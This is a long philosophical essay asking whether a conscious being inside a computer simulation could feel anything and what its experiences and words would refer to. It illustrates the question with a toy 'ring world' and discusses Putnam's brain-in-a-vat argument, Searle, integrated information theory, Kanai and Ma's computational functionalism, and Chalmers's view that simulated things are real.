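# Can experiences inside a simulated world be about that world, or felt as part of it?

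## What does the question ask?

A computer simulation is a program that stores a description of a system in memory and updates it step by step according to rules. In *Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2022) lists simulations of bridges, climates, galaxies and networks of neurons, and expects that there may one day be simulated people with simulated brains and bodies. If such a person had experiences, philosophers would ask what those experiences were of. The person's surroundings would exist only as patterns of data in a machine, and it is not obvious that anyone could see or fear patterns of data, or feel at home among them.

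A very small simulation, the *ring world*, will serve as an example. It has eight places in a circle, numbered 1 to 8, and one inhabitant, which moves one step either way at each tick of the clock. A step forward from place 8 ends at place 1. Rain falls at place 3, and a lamp stands at place 4. The machine that runs the simulation, the *host computer*, uses one memory cell per place to store the rain. The cell for place 3 holds a 1, and the others hold a 0. A second set of cells stores the lamp in the same way. Nothing in the machine is wet, and the cells can be anywhere on the chip, because it is the rule for taking steps that makes the places a circle.

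The inhabitant is a set of numbers in the same memory. At each tick, its part of the program reads the rain number and the lamp number for the place where it stands, changes its inner state, and picks the next step. One of its inner cells, W, switches on when the rain number at its place is 1. At each of the six places with neither rain nor lamp, it reads two zeros, so it can keep track of where it is only by counting steps. A creature made of a few memory cells is a poor candidate for experience, so the inhabitant's part of the program may be as complex as we like, up to a full simulation of a human brain, while the surroundings stay small.

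Now let the inhabitant arrive at place 3, so that W switches on. Four questions arise here that are easy to run together.

Does the inhabitant feel anything, or do the numbers change without any accompanying experience? This question is only about consciousness, and answering it would not settle the other questions.

If it does have an experience as of getting rained on, what is that experience about? It could be about the simulated rain at place 3, the 1 in the host's memory, or the electrical charge that stores the 1. It might instead be about ordinary rain, because that is what the programmers had in mind when they labelled the cell. Or it might be about nothing that exists, like a daydream of a unicorn.

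The question is also about presence, meaning whether the inhabitant feels that it is *there*, in the rain, one step from the lamp. A thought can be about a place without any feeling of presence, as when someone in a dry office thinks about rain in Lima. Presence can also conflict with belief. Chalmers recalls being terrified on a virtual plank across a canyon, even though he was sure that an ordinary floor lay just beneath it.

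Finally, could the inhabitant find out what its own states represent? An engineer can look up W in the program listing and read "rain", but the inhabitant has no listing. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, argues that a string of bits has meaning only given a decoder defined from outside, and that a different decoder would give it a different meaning. Conscious states seem to be unlike this, since the brain state of a person who sees a red square could not equally well be the experience of a green triangle. Lässig measures the ambiguity of a representation R as the conditional entropy H(I|R), which is the uncertainty about the interpretation I that remains once R is known. The value is zero if only one interpretation fits. It would be one bit if one knew only that W is on, and "rain here" and "lamp here" were equally likely and the only possible readings.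 Whether anything within the inhabitant could reduce this ambiguity to zero is a separate question from what W is in fact about.

### Three kinds of inhabitant

So far the ring world's inhabitant has been part of the program, but it need not be. In *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an excerpt from *Reality+* published in Nautilus, Chalmers counts people as living in a simulation when their sensory inputs come from it and their motor outputs affect it, wherever their brains are. This definition is sensible for his purposes, but it groups together creatures in quite different situations.

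A *simulated being* is a conscious system whose workings, body and surroundings are all produced by the same simulation. Chalmers calls this a pure sim. The inhabitant described above is a simulated being if it is conscious.

A *connected system* is a brain or machine that is outside the simulation but gets all its input from it. We could connect one to the ring world by replacing the inhabitant's part of the program with a living brain in a vat, a case that Hilary Putnam made famous. Electrodes would turn the rain and lamp numbers into nerve signals, and the brain's motor signals would determine the next step. Chalmers calls the biological version a biosim. Biosims and pure sims can meet in one simulation, as in *The Matrix*, where Agent Smith is a pure sim and Neo starts out as a biosim, with his body in a pod and his senses wired to a computer.

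The third inhabitant is a person wearing a headset. Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, defines virtual reality as an environment that is immersive, interactive and computer-generated. An ordinary video game on a desktop screen doesn't qualify because it does not immerse the player. The headset gives its wearer the sights and sounds of the ring world, but she still feels the real floor under her feet, and she can take the headset off. She also has a body and a past outside the simulation, where she learned what rain was by standing in it.

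These differences matter for all four questions. Hardly anyone doubts that the headset wearer has experiences, and a living brain in a vat would presumably have them too, but whether a simulated being is conscious is disputed. On the question of what an experience is about, the subject's past may matter a lot. A brain that spent forty years in an ordinary head before it entered the vat brings a concept of rain with it, whereas a brain wired to the ring world from the beginning has encountered rain only as a signal computed from a number. (Chalmers distinguishes temporary from permanent simulations, though he makes little of the distinction in the excerpt.) Only headset wearers can report on presence today, and applying their reports to a creature with no body outside the simulation requires a further argument. The headset wearer can also find out what the simulated rain is by asking the programmers,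 which the other two cannot do.

### Vehicle, content and reference

When the inhabitant has an experience of rain, the state that does the representing is the *vehicle*, in this case W, a charge in a circuit. The *content* is what the experience presents as being so, perhaps that it is raining here. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, starts from much the same distinction, describing a representation as a state internal to an agent that has content or stands in for something. Vehicle and content need not resemble each other, so W can be dry even if what it represents is wet. If a living brain took the inhabitant's place, a pattern of firing neurons might carry the same content as W.

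Content is also distinct from the attitude a creature takes to it. For example, believing that it is raining and hoping that it is raining are different kinds of mental state with the same content (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Externalism About Mental Content*, 2002).

Correlation alone does not determine what a vehicle represents. W is on when rain falls on the inhabitant. In the ring world, rain falls only at place 3, one step short of the lamp, so W is also on exactly when the inhabitant stands there. Judging by correlation alone, W could represent "rain", "place 3" or "just before the lamp". Baker and colleagues find the same ambiguity in real brains. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. On a purely informational view, such a cell plausibly represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture, all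 at once.

A second weakness of correlation is that it leaves no room for mistakes. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image, so that she reaches left for an object on her right. Her visual system seems to misrepresent where the object is. Yet her inner states depend on the scene as closely as anyone else's do, so measuring the information they carry would not reveal the error.

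For reasons like these, many philosophers require that a system also *use* a state before they call it a representation. The ring world's inhabitant might hold the rain number in a cell that no other part of its program ever reads. That cell would carry information, perhaps even useful information, but it would not affect what the inhabitant does. If instead the program makes the inhabitant turn round whenever W is on, W has effects, and we can ask what it would have to be about for turning round to be a sensible response. Baker and colleagues think different research projects need different notions of representation, and they do not rule that one is correct. That is reasonable for laboratory work, but it means that "W represents rain" can be true in one sense and false in another.

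*Reference* is the relation between a word or thought and the particular thing or kind it picks out. It is narrower than content. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) points out that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are true of the same animals, assuming that every animal with one organ has the other, but differ in meaning. His term for the set of things a term is true of is *extension*. In the ring world, "the rainy place" and "the place just before the lamp" both pick out place 3. An inhabitant that had always walked in the dark with the lamp switched off could think of place 3 as the rainy place but not as the place just before the lamp.

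An experience is *veridical* when its content matches how things are. Some errors in the ring world are easy to describe. For example, if a fault switches W on at place 6, where the rain number is 0, the inhabitant seems to have an experience of rain where there is no rain of any sort. It is much harder to say whether its experience at place 3 is veridical when everything works as designed. If the content is that H2O is falling, the experience is wrong, because there is no H2O in the ring world. If the content is only that the usual stuff is falling, whatever that stuff is, the experience could be right. So we cannot decide whether the inhabitant is under an illusion until we know the content of its experiences.

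### Does content depend on the surroundings?

*Externalism* about content is the view that content depends partly on things outside the system. *Internalism* is the view that internally identical systems share their contents, whatever surrounds them. Both sides agree that surroundings *cause* thoughts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* explains that externalists also take contents to depend on the world in a constitutive manner, meaning that outside items help make the content what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with mosquito bites and cancer. A mark on the skin is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it, so a surgeon's perfect copy of the mark is not a bite. Radiation from outside may cause cancer, but whether someone has cancer is determined by the state of their body.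 Externalists think that at least some contents are like mosquito bites, and they call such contents *wide*. Internalists think that contents are like cancer, or *narrow*.

In most of this debate, the boundary between inside and outside is the skin. That boundary can't be applied directly to a simulated being, because its brain and the rain around it are both numbers in one memory. The natural substitute is the boundary of the inhabitant's own part of the computation. W is inside that boundary and the rain cell for place 3 is outside it, though the two might be stored side by side on the chip.

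The standard case for externalism is Twin Earth. Putnam imagines a planet just like Earth, down to its English speakers, except that the liquid in its lakes and seas is a different compound, XYZ, which tastes like water and quenches thirst. The year is 1750, when nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, with the same feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" still refers to H2O while his twin's refers to XYZ, so the state of a speaker's mind does not by itself determine what his words refer to.

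Putnam's argument was about words, but later philosophers extended it to thoughts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Oscar believes that water quenches thirst, while his twin, who has never come across any water, believes that twin-water does. Not everyone accepts this. Peter Unger suggested that XYZ might be another kind of water, depending on how one fills in the story. Jerry Fodor granted that the twins' thoughts differ in wide content but held that they also share a narrow content, which he took to be a function from contexts to wide contents. The function yields a thought about H2O on Earth and a thought about XYZ on Twin Earth. Twin Earth may show only that some contents are wide, since the thought that something exists looks the same on any planet. In a 2009 poll of analytic philosophers that the encyclopedia cites, 51.1% accepted or leaned toward externalism, 20%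 favoured internalism, and the rest gave some other answer.

Most arguments about the content of an experience assume that the experience exists. In the Nautilus excerpt, Chalmers sets the problem of consciousness aside by considering connected brains, which are biological and presumably conscious like any others. This approach is not available for a simulated being. We have to assume for the sake of argument that it is conscious, and then ask what its experiences would be about. Chalmers (2024) remarks in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that the dispute over whether simulated beings are conscious is likely to continue.

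## Could anything be felt inside a simulation?

The best-known reason for saying no is the philosopher John Searle's comparison with the weather. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he observes that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asks why anyone would expect simulated understanding to understand anything. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines. But he argues that running a program is never enough by itself, and that a machine could think only if it had causal powers equivalent to those of a brain. He later argued that a computational model of consciousness is likewise no more conscious than a model of London's rainstorms is wet.

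A well-known reply is that a simulated storm wets neither the computer nor its owner, but may wet simulated people. It comes from *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), a dialogue by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in which three students argue about thinking machines. In the ring world, the rain at place 3 leaves the host computer dry, but if W makes the inhabitant turn round there, the rain has driven the inhabitant off. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) similarly reply that simulated water need not be H2O to play, within the simulation, the causal roles that make a virtual body float or salt dissolve.

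This works as an account of rain, but it assumes there is somebody at place 3 to get wet. If we put a simulated stone there and gave it a cell that the rain number switches on, the stone would be wet in the same sense as the inhabitant, but nobody would conclude that it felt cold. The reply depends on simulated people already being subjects, and whether they can be is the point at issue.

The example of a simulated storm also doesn't tell us what to expect of minds, because only some simulations do what the original does. A simulated calculator really adds, but a simulated stomach doesn't digest food. Searle in effect groups minds with stomachs, his opponents group them with calculators, and the storm gives no reason to prefer either grouping. Wetness is a relation between water and what it touches, so we can say that simulated rain wets simulated skin and not ours. It is hard to say that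 pain is likewise relative to the simulation, because if an inhabitant is in pain, then somebody is in pain.

### Who decides what a program simulates?

Another objection concerns the labels. The programmers of the ring world called one set of cells "rain" and another "lamp". Suppose a second team gets a copy of the machine without the labels and decides that the eight places are rooms around a courtyard, with a radio playing in room 3 and a cat asleep in room 4. Every memory state fits their interpretation as well as it fits ours. A third team might take the numbers for a knitting pattern, and on their interpretation the machine simulates no world at all. If people outside decide what the machine simulates by interpreting it, it seems they also decide whether anybody in there is in pain. That can't be right, because whether someone is in pain doesn't depend on an outsider's interpretation.

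In *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, the physicist Igor Salom (2020) imagines an android called Data, whose computer brain reproduces human behaviour. He argues that if classical physics fully explains consciousness, Data must be conscious if a human is, because no objective test could show that only one of them has experiences. Moving Data's processor from his head to a nearby computer would make no difference, and neither would replacing the signals from his cameras with computed ones, so an android who exists only in a simulation could be as conscious as we are. Salom then imagines a simulated door slamming on Data's finger. Data goes from contentment to shock to pain, but an engineer inspecting the machine would find only zeros and ones changing according to rules. A monitor would show the door, but only because someone designed it to turn the bits into pictures for human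 eyes. Salom asks whether the bits still have "this and only this interpretation" when nobody is there to interpret them.

Salom next imagines running the simulation on a wooden machine that writes X's and O's in sand, one row for each state. He then replaces it with a machine that copies the rows from an earlier run, so the sand moves in the same way both times. He considers a series of hybrids between the two machines and argues that no small change from one to the next could end the experience. So if the first run produces pain, copying it should too, and so should writing down one enormous number. Salom finds this absurd, but he can't deny that brains have experiences. He therefore gives up the assumption that classical physics is sufficient, rather than concluding that simulated pain is impossible.

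The copying machine is the weak step in the argument. In the original machine, each new row depends on the row above it, so if we changed a mark, later rows would be computed from the changed row. The copier takes its marks from the old log, so the same change would not affect what it writes next. Salom knows that the two machines compute differently, but he thinks classical physics contains only motions of wood and sand. Yet this difference is just as physical, since anyone could detect it by smoothing out a mark and watching what happens next.

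Triviality arguments take the worry about interpretation further. Suppose that a system runs a program whenever we can match its successive physical states to the program's successive states. In 1988, Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system then runs every finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

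We can apply the trick to the ring world. Suppose the inhabitant walks once round the circle, standing at places 1 to 8 in turn, with W on only at place 3. A rock on the window sill warms in the sun and passes through eight slightly different physical states, r1 to r8. We define "at place 1" as r1, "at place 2" as r2, and so on, and we define "W on" as r3. By these definitions, the rock has run the ring world. For a second lap, through states r9 to r16, we redefine "W on" as "r3 or r11", and the places in the same way. If running the right program were enough for experience, the rock would have the inhabitant's experiences, and any others that a finite program can produce. So either running a program isn't enough, or this is a bad definition of running one.

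### Kanai and Ma's answer

Kanai and Ma think the definition is at fault. They hold that if consciousness depends on computation at all, it depends on computational structure that a system has by itself, regardless of how anyone describes it. They call this position intrinsic computational functionalism, and begin by distinguishing several meanings of "simulation".

A machine *externally simulates* a target when an observer interprets the machine's states as states of the target, as when a forecaster reads certain numbers as air pressure. In this case the observer does decide what is being simulated, and the courtyard reading of the ring world is as good as the rain reading.

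A machine *implements* a computation when its physical states correspond to the computation's states and the transitions match for all the inputs and disturbances over which the computation is defined, not just on one recorded run. The rock fails this condition. If the inhabitant had turned back at place 2, it would have returned to place 1, but our list of definitions doesn't specify anything we could do to the rock in r2 that would count as making the inhabitant turn back.

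A machine *intrinsically realizes* a computation when it implements the computation using states that are the machine's own. Each state must affect how the machine behaves and how it responds to interference. Kanai and Ma think an observer might find a code that matches the states of some complex system to those of a program across many inputs, even though the code, rather than the system, determines how the states are grouped. Such a system would implement the program without realizing it. On their view, only realization matters for consciousness, so a machine need not also *duplicate* the brain's material.

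In earlier work, Kanai and Ma identified a system's own states by their future behaviour. Let x be a state, w any sequence of future inputs, and b_x(w) the output that the system gives if it starts in x and receives w. Two states x and y count as the same if b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every w. Merging all such states gives what mathematicians call a quotient, without using any labels. The ring world's inhabitant has pairs of rain and lamp numbers as inputs and steps as outputs. Two states that differ only in a cell that nothing reads lead to the same steps whatever inputs follow, so they merge, but two states that differ only in W stay separate if W makes the inhabitant turn round.

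Any two systems with the same complete input-output behaviour have the same quotient. For example, a gigantic table that listed the right response to every possible history would have the same quotient as a simulated human brain. This is a problem because many theories of consciousness are about what happens inside a system, such as signals that loop back or information that becomes available throughout the brain.

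Kanai and Ma illustrate the point with a machine that has two binary cells, x and y. At each tick, it receives a bit u. Cell x takes the old value of y, and cell y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and u is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is x. If both cells start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1, the outputs, including the initial one, are 0, 0, 1, 0. A one-way circuit with a fresh pair of cells for each tick gives the same outputs for as many ticks as it has pairs. So does a table that stores the answer for each input history. To hold y at 1 in the original machine, we fix one cell, and the output is 1 from the next tick on. In the one-way circuit, we have to fix a different cell for every tick, and the table has no part that functions as y.

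So they expand the definition to include internal mechanisms. Two states now count as the same only if they would respond alike to every admissible intervention, inside the system or at its edge, as measured by every admissible reading of its parts. Interventions and readings are admissible if they belong to the system's own physical organization. Much depends on what counts as admissible. For example, the definition distinguishes the two-cell machine from the one-way circuit only if holding one cell fixed over many ticks counts as a single intervention, and a defender of the circuit could dispute that.

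Tim Maudlin raised a puzzle about such definitions in 1989. A machine may need extra parts to respond correctly to certain inputs, and if those inputs never arrive, the parts never move. The puzzle is why these idle parts should affect what anyone feels now. Kanai and Ma answer that they shouldn't, because a part counts only if it helps to produce the current state, as y does at every tick. This condition also deals with Salom's copier, because the row it has just written does not help to produce the next one. But it is unclear how long a part may stay idle before it stops counting, and many neurons in a working brain are silent at any given moment.

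Kanai and Ma set the system's boundary according to whatever grounds the experience in the original. If a person's experience depends only on her brain, reproducing the brain's organization is enough. If it also depends on her heartbeat and on how the view changes when she turns her head, the copy needs a body and surroundings that play the same roles, although these can be virtual. In the ring world, the circle of places and the rain number at place 3 might then be part of the system that has the experience.

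Kanai and Ma's main result assumes that a property Q relevant to consciousness, such as being in pain, depends only on K(P), the organization of a system P at some chosen level of detail. Under that assumption, if a brain B and a machine M have the same organization, so that K(B) ≅ K(M), then Q(M) = Q(B), and the machine is in pain if the brain is. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the argument rests mainly on the assumption and on what they mean by the same organization. Since no machine will match a brain exactly, they add an approximate version. If a difference of size d in organization changes experience by at most L × d, for some fixed number L, then a close enough copy will have nearly the same experience.

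This means we can't conclude that something feels nothing just because it is a simulation. The result doesn't show that consciousness depends on organization, or that any existing computer has the right organization. The mathematics covers only deterministic systems with finitely many states that change in discrete steps. Kanai and Ma also have no rule for choosing the level of detail, though one machine may have one organization at the level of its transistors and another at the level of its simulated neurons. Nor does the result settle whether the rain reading or the radio reading is correct, because both give the machine the same organization and differ only in their labels, which don't count. If the inhabitant feels something, it does so on either reading, but what its experience is about remains open.

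### Does an ordinary computer have the right causes inside it?

According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a certain kind of causal structure in a physical system. Tononi and Koch (2014) write in *Consciousness* that even a computer that simulated every synapse of a human brain would experience next to nothing. The theory's measure, Φ, is roughly how much a whole constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. To calculate Φ, one divides the system where the division makes the least difference and measures what is lost. Only a complex, a set of elements for which Φ reaches a local maximum, has an experience. That experience, including whatever meaning it has, is identical to the complex's causal structure.

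Tononi and Koch compare consciousness to mass. A simulation of a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer, and a simulated value of Φ doesn't make anything conscious. This repeats Searle's point about the storm, but they add another argument. The computer running the simulation is as real as a brain, so it has a causal structure of its own. Finding that structure means starting with physical components such as transistors and looking for the sets of components and the timescale at which Φ is greatest. Tononi and Koch suspect that an ordinary computer would break up into many tiny complexes with low Φ, operating at the speed of the processor's clock, because each element in a digital circuit exchanges signals with only a few others. They accept that even a photodiode wired to a one-bit memory may have a trace of experience. There might then be traces of experience in the host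 computer's circuits while rain falls at place 3, but none would belong to the inhabitant.

They say they "suspect" this, and they give no calculation for a whole computer. According to Kanai and Ma's summary, Findlay, Marshall, Albantakis and colleagues argue in *Dissociating artificial intelligence from artificial consciousness* (2024) that, if IIT is right, a stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory, can perform all the same functions as another system of on-off elements without matching its experience.

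Kanai and Ma object that starting from transistors means choosing the units from outside, when the system's own units might be combinations of hardware elements. They also question IIT's principle of exclusion, under which a system has experience at only one level of detail, the one with the most integrated information. Without exclusion, a simulated brain might have experiences at its own coarser level, whatever happens among the transistors. Tononi and Koch base the principle on what experience is like for a person, who has one stream of it at one speed, with no faster or slower streams on top. That is weak evidence about the rest of the person's brain, because she wouldn't notice a second stream if it belonged to another subject. However, Kanai and Ma don't claim that exclusion is false, and if it is true, it may rule out the possibility they raise for simulated beings.

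Someone who doesn't accept IIT can also deny that a brain simulation on an ordinary computer would feel anything. In *Are We Sims?*, Beisbart (2014) grants for the sake of argument that the right structure would produce experience in any material, and asks what structure a general-purpose computer shares with a brain that it simulates. Each time the computer prints a line of results, we can pair the machine state that caused the printout with a state of the brain. These machine states occur in the same order as the brain states, which is why simulations are useful for prediction.

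But the parts of the computer don't interact as the parts of the brain do. Beisbart's example is a simulation of particles that exert forces on one another. Each particle's position depends on the positions of all the others, but the register that stores it gets its value from only a few other registers, under the control of stored instructions. Nothing among the particles corresponds to those instructions. The computer may also store the same variable in different places at different times. The hardware of a computer that simulates a brain is much like that of one that simulates a galaxy, and Beisbart finds it incredible that only the first should be conscious. His argument doesn't cover special-purpose machines whose components are connected as neurons are.

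Part of this doesn't apply to the ring world, since each place keeps the same rain cell throughout, but the point about instructions still does. The rain number affects W only through the processor, which reads the number, follows the program and then sets W. Still, W does depend on the rain number, because if someone changes the number at place 3 to 0, W stays off when the inhabitant arrives. For Kanai and Ma, a dependence of this kind could be part of the machine's own organization, and they leave open whether a stored-program computer has enough of it to match a brain. Beisbart wants the machine's parts to interact as the brain's parts do. We probably can't settle which of these consciousness requires without a theory of consciousness that we have independent reason to believe.

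### Doubts about substrate independence

*Substrate independence* is the idea that the same mind could exist in different materials. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, thinks that it comes in degrees and that there isn't much of it. He begins with timing. If a simulated process takes a millisecond longer than the one in the brain, the two differ, and if the process is the basis of an experience, he thinks the experience also lasts a little longer. In his view, a simulation can be functionally similar to a brain to various degrees, but the "perfect" simulation that philosophers often imagine is an ill-posed standard.

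Godfrey-Smith also bets that experience depends on the interplay between two kinds of electrical activity in the brain, a view that draws on Bruno van Swinderen's research on flies. Neurons send each other discrete pulses, called spikes. Slower electrical rhythms also occur across large parts of the brain, as ions move through cell membranes in amounts too small to set off a spike. The rhythms raise or lower the chance of a spike, and the spikes affect the rhythms in turn. One neuron can take part in the activity of different groups, depending on exactly when it fires. A computer could hold a number for the voltage at each point and update the numbers very fast, but that would only represent the rhythms. He thinks a conscious machine would need a version of the rhythms themselves, with the right physical relations between its parts.

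This affects a popular argument for substrate independence, which Chalmers has defended. Imagine that surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. Her behaviour never changes, and it would be odd if her experience faded away without her noticing. Godfrey-Smith denies that her behaviour would stay exactly the same. A different material would change the timing of some of her movements by a millisecond, and these changes would add up as the surgeons went on. Small differences don't by themselves show that her experience would fade. The approximate version of Kanai and Ma's result allows for them, if small changes in organization make only small changes in experience. But after the last replacement, the total change may no longer be small, so the argument doesn't support substrate independence in the way it seemed to.

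Kanai and Ma can accept all of this. If rhythms, metabolism or electric fields help ground consciousness, they belong in the organization that a machine has to reproduce, and a simulation without them fails. They add that critics must say which feature is missing and why it matters. Godfrey-Smith rejects arguments about who has the burden of proof, and he seems right here. Nobody has shown whether experience needs the brain's rhythms, and he admits that he can't prove substrate independence false.

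### What each verdict means for the inhabitants

If consciousness depends on organization, as Kanai and Ma suppose, then a simulated being could feel the rain at place 3, provided the host computer really has the organization of a conscious system. A handful of memory cells almost certainly lacks it, but a fully simulated human brain might have it, depending on which level of detail matters for consciousness.

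If IIT is correct and ordinary computers break up as Tononi and Koch expect, there is no such subject on an ordinary computer, however detailed the program. Godfrey-Smith's bet, if correct, also rules out an experience like ours there. Asking what a simulated being's experience is about would then be hypothetical, like asking what a character in a novel would see if she were real.

The case for feeling is stronger for a living brain connected to the simulation from outside. Even in a vat, the brain keeps its neurons, rhythms and causal structure, so neither IIT nor the biological objections give a reason to think it feels nothing. The only complication is Kanai and Ma's boundary, because if a body and surroundings are part of what grounds experience, the vat and the simulation have to supply working substitutes for them. For a connected machine, being outside the simulation doesn't strengthen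 the case. If the machine is an ordinary computer, IIT's proponents will judge it as they judge the host.

Someone who accepts IIT or Beisbart's argument could still try to put a conscious artificial inhabitant in the ring world by building its brain from components connected as neurons are. The places, the rain and the lamp could still be simulated on the ordinary computer. But the inhabitant's brain would then operate outside the simulation, so the inhabitant would be a connected system rather than a simulated being.

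## What would a simulated being's words and thoughts refer to?

Suppose that the ring world's inhabitant is conscious, has always lived there, and talks to itself in something that sounds like English. When W switches on at place 3, it thinks "It's raining." The inhabitant has never encountered water, so we can't assume that it means by "raining" what we mean. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam argued that a brain that had spent its whole life in a vat could not think about real trees.

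### Putnam's argument

In Putnam's example, every sentient being is a brain in a vat and always has been, and automatic machinery feeds the brains their nerve signals. One of them thinks "There is a tree in front of me." Putnam's reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A word refers to a thing or a kind only if the speaker's use of it has a suitable causal link to that thing or kind.
2. A lifelong brain in a vat has no suitable causal link to trees.
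3. So its word "tree" does not refer to trees.

Support for the first premise comes largely from cases like Twin Earth, where Oscar and his twin refer to different liquids with "water" because each has dealt with only one of them. Names seem to work in a similar way. *Skepticism revisited* (Hanley 2016) uses the example of Tucson. Someone who has never been there can think about the city because he got its name through a chain of speakers that leads back to it. A brain that has spent its whole life in a vat has no such chain linking its word "Tucson" to the city, even if the vat is in Tucson.

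The brain couldn't make up for the missing causal link by thinking of trees as tall things with leaves, because "leaves" needs a causal link just as "tree" does. Chalmers, in *The Externalist and the Structuralist Responses To Skepticism*, points out that it is much harder to tell a Twin Earth story about "and", "zero" or "computer", so these words may refer to the same things whatever the speaker has encountered. If so, the first premise isn't true of every word, but Putnam's conclusion about "tree" only needs it to be true of words like "tree".

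The second premise needs more care in the ring world, because there is a causal route from ordinary rain to the inhabitant's word. The programmers had stood in the rain, decided to put some in their program, and created the cells that switch W on. Putnam rules out such a route by supposing that the vats and their machinery came about by chance. The ring world has programmers, so we have to ask whether a route through their minds is suitable. It probably isn't. The programmers would have written the same eight cells if they had been thinking of a radio in room 3, so nothing specific to rain reaches the inhabitant. The case would be less clear for a large weather simulation based on measurements of real storms, because the way its rain behaved would depend on how real rain behaves.

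### Experiences, signals and variables

If the brain's word "tree" doesn't refer to trees, it may refer to something else. Putnam mentions three candidates without choosing among them: trees "in the image", the electrical impulses that cause the brain's tree experiences, and the features of the program that cause those impulses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* takes "the image" to mean the brain's succession of experiences.

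These candidates all have counterparts in the ring world. "Rain" could refer to the kind of cold, pattering experience the inhabitant has when W is on. It could refer to the signal that carries a 1 from the rain cell to the inhabitant's part of the program, which is the nearest thing a simulated being has to Putnam's impulses. Or it could refer to the rain variable, the part of the program that gives each place its rain number.

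When the inhabitant stands at place 3 and everything works, "It's raining here" is true on any of these readings. If it then walks to place 6 and thinks "It's still raining at place 3," nobody is having a rain experience and no signal is on its way to W, but the rain variable for place 3 is still 1. The thought is true if "rain" refers to that variable, and otherwise seems false. Someone who thinks "rain" refers to experiences could say that rain at place 3 consists in the fact that the inhabitant would feel it if it went there, but the inhabitant would feel it only because the variable is 1.

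A fault gives the opposite result. Suppose a stray signal switches W on at place 6, where the rain number is 0, and the inhabitant thinks "It's raining here." Putnam suggests that if "tree" refers to impulses, the brain's thought is true as long as the machinery is sending the kind of impulse that normally produces the experience. By that standard the inhabitant is right, since the usual signal has just arrived. The thought is also true if "rain" refers to the experience. We would ordinarily call the thought an error, and it is one only if "rain" refers to the variable.

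But "the rain variable" could mean either the charge in particular memory cells or whatever plays the variable's part in the program. Suppose that while the inhabitant is at place 6, the host computer moves the rain numbers to another part of its memory, stores an unrelated file in the old cells, and has the program read the rain numbers from the new address. If "rain" referred to the charge in the old cell, the inhabitant's thought about rain at place 3 would now be about part of that file. Yet nothing in the ring world has changed, and W will switch on as before when the inhabitant gets back to place 3. If "rain" refers to whatever plays the variable's part in the program, the thought is still about the rain after the move.

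Bucchioni and Declos (2023) discuss a similar problem about virtual reality. Following Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman, they distinguish the view that a virtual object is identical to a digital object from the view that it is a distinct thing that depends on one. They argue against the first view by pointing out that the same virtual object can have different data structures on different headsets. A defender of that view might reply that there are two matching objects, one on each headset. This reply is less convincing for the ring world, where there is only one machine and the rain never stops.

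### What a causal theory leaves open

We can't work out what the inhabitant's word "rain" refers to just from knowing that a word refers to something that causes its use. The charge in the cell, the variable, the signal, W and the programmers' decision to have rain at all each help cause the inhabitant's thought.

Chalmers (2003) makes this complaint in general terms in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*. Saying that reference requires a causal connection does not explain what sort of causal connection is enough. His example is phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. Real fires led them to use the word, but there was no phlogiston, so the word referred to nothing. The inhabitant's word "rain" could also refer to nothing if it applies only to drops of liquid falling through space, since there may be none in the ring world.

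Putnam says that, on some theories of reference, the brain is right when it thinks "There is a tree in front of me." Chalmers objects that this requires an especially crude causal theory, on which having the right causes is enough for reference. It may also require a principle of charity, a rule that we should prefer interpretations on which a speaker's beliefs are mostly true. We relied on a similar rule when we preferred the variable to the signal, because the variable made better sense of what the inhabitant thinks at places 3 and 6. Such a rule narrows the choice of interpretations, but it is hard to see why a creature would be right just because we *could* interpret it as right.

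The same difficulty arises for programs that nobody thinks are conscious. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a neural network that gives a mortgage applicant a score of 550, and ask what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. They favour an externalist answer, but think existing externalist theories are too closely tailored to humans. This is a reason for caution about the ring world too. We learned what a suitable causal link is from people who point at trees and teach each other words, whereas the inhabitant's only contact with rain is one number per tick.

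### Is the rain real, and made of bits?

Chalmers gets a more definite answer by asking what we should believe about our surroundings if we learned that we had always been in a simulation. His *Matrix Hypothesis* is that our minds have always received all their inputs from, and sent all their outputs to, a designed computer simulation of a world. He argues that this is a hypothesis about what trees are made of, although it seems to imply that there are no trees.

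Physicists might discover a level of bits beneath quarks and electrons, governed by an algorithm that produces everything physics describes. We would conclude that electrons were made of something more basic, as molecules are, not that they didn't exist. Trees would also still exist if beings outside our space and time had created the universe, or if our minds were outside physical space and interacted with it, as Descartes believed. Chalmers combines these ideas, adds that the creators designed the computation as a simulation of a world, and calls the result the *Metaphysical Hypothesis*. Neither the combined hypothesis nor any of its parts implies that there are no trees. It describes the same situation as the Matrix Hypothesis, so anyone who accepts that they are in a matrix should believe that trees exist and are made of bits.

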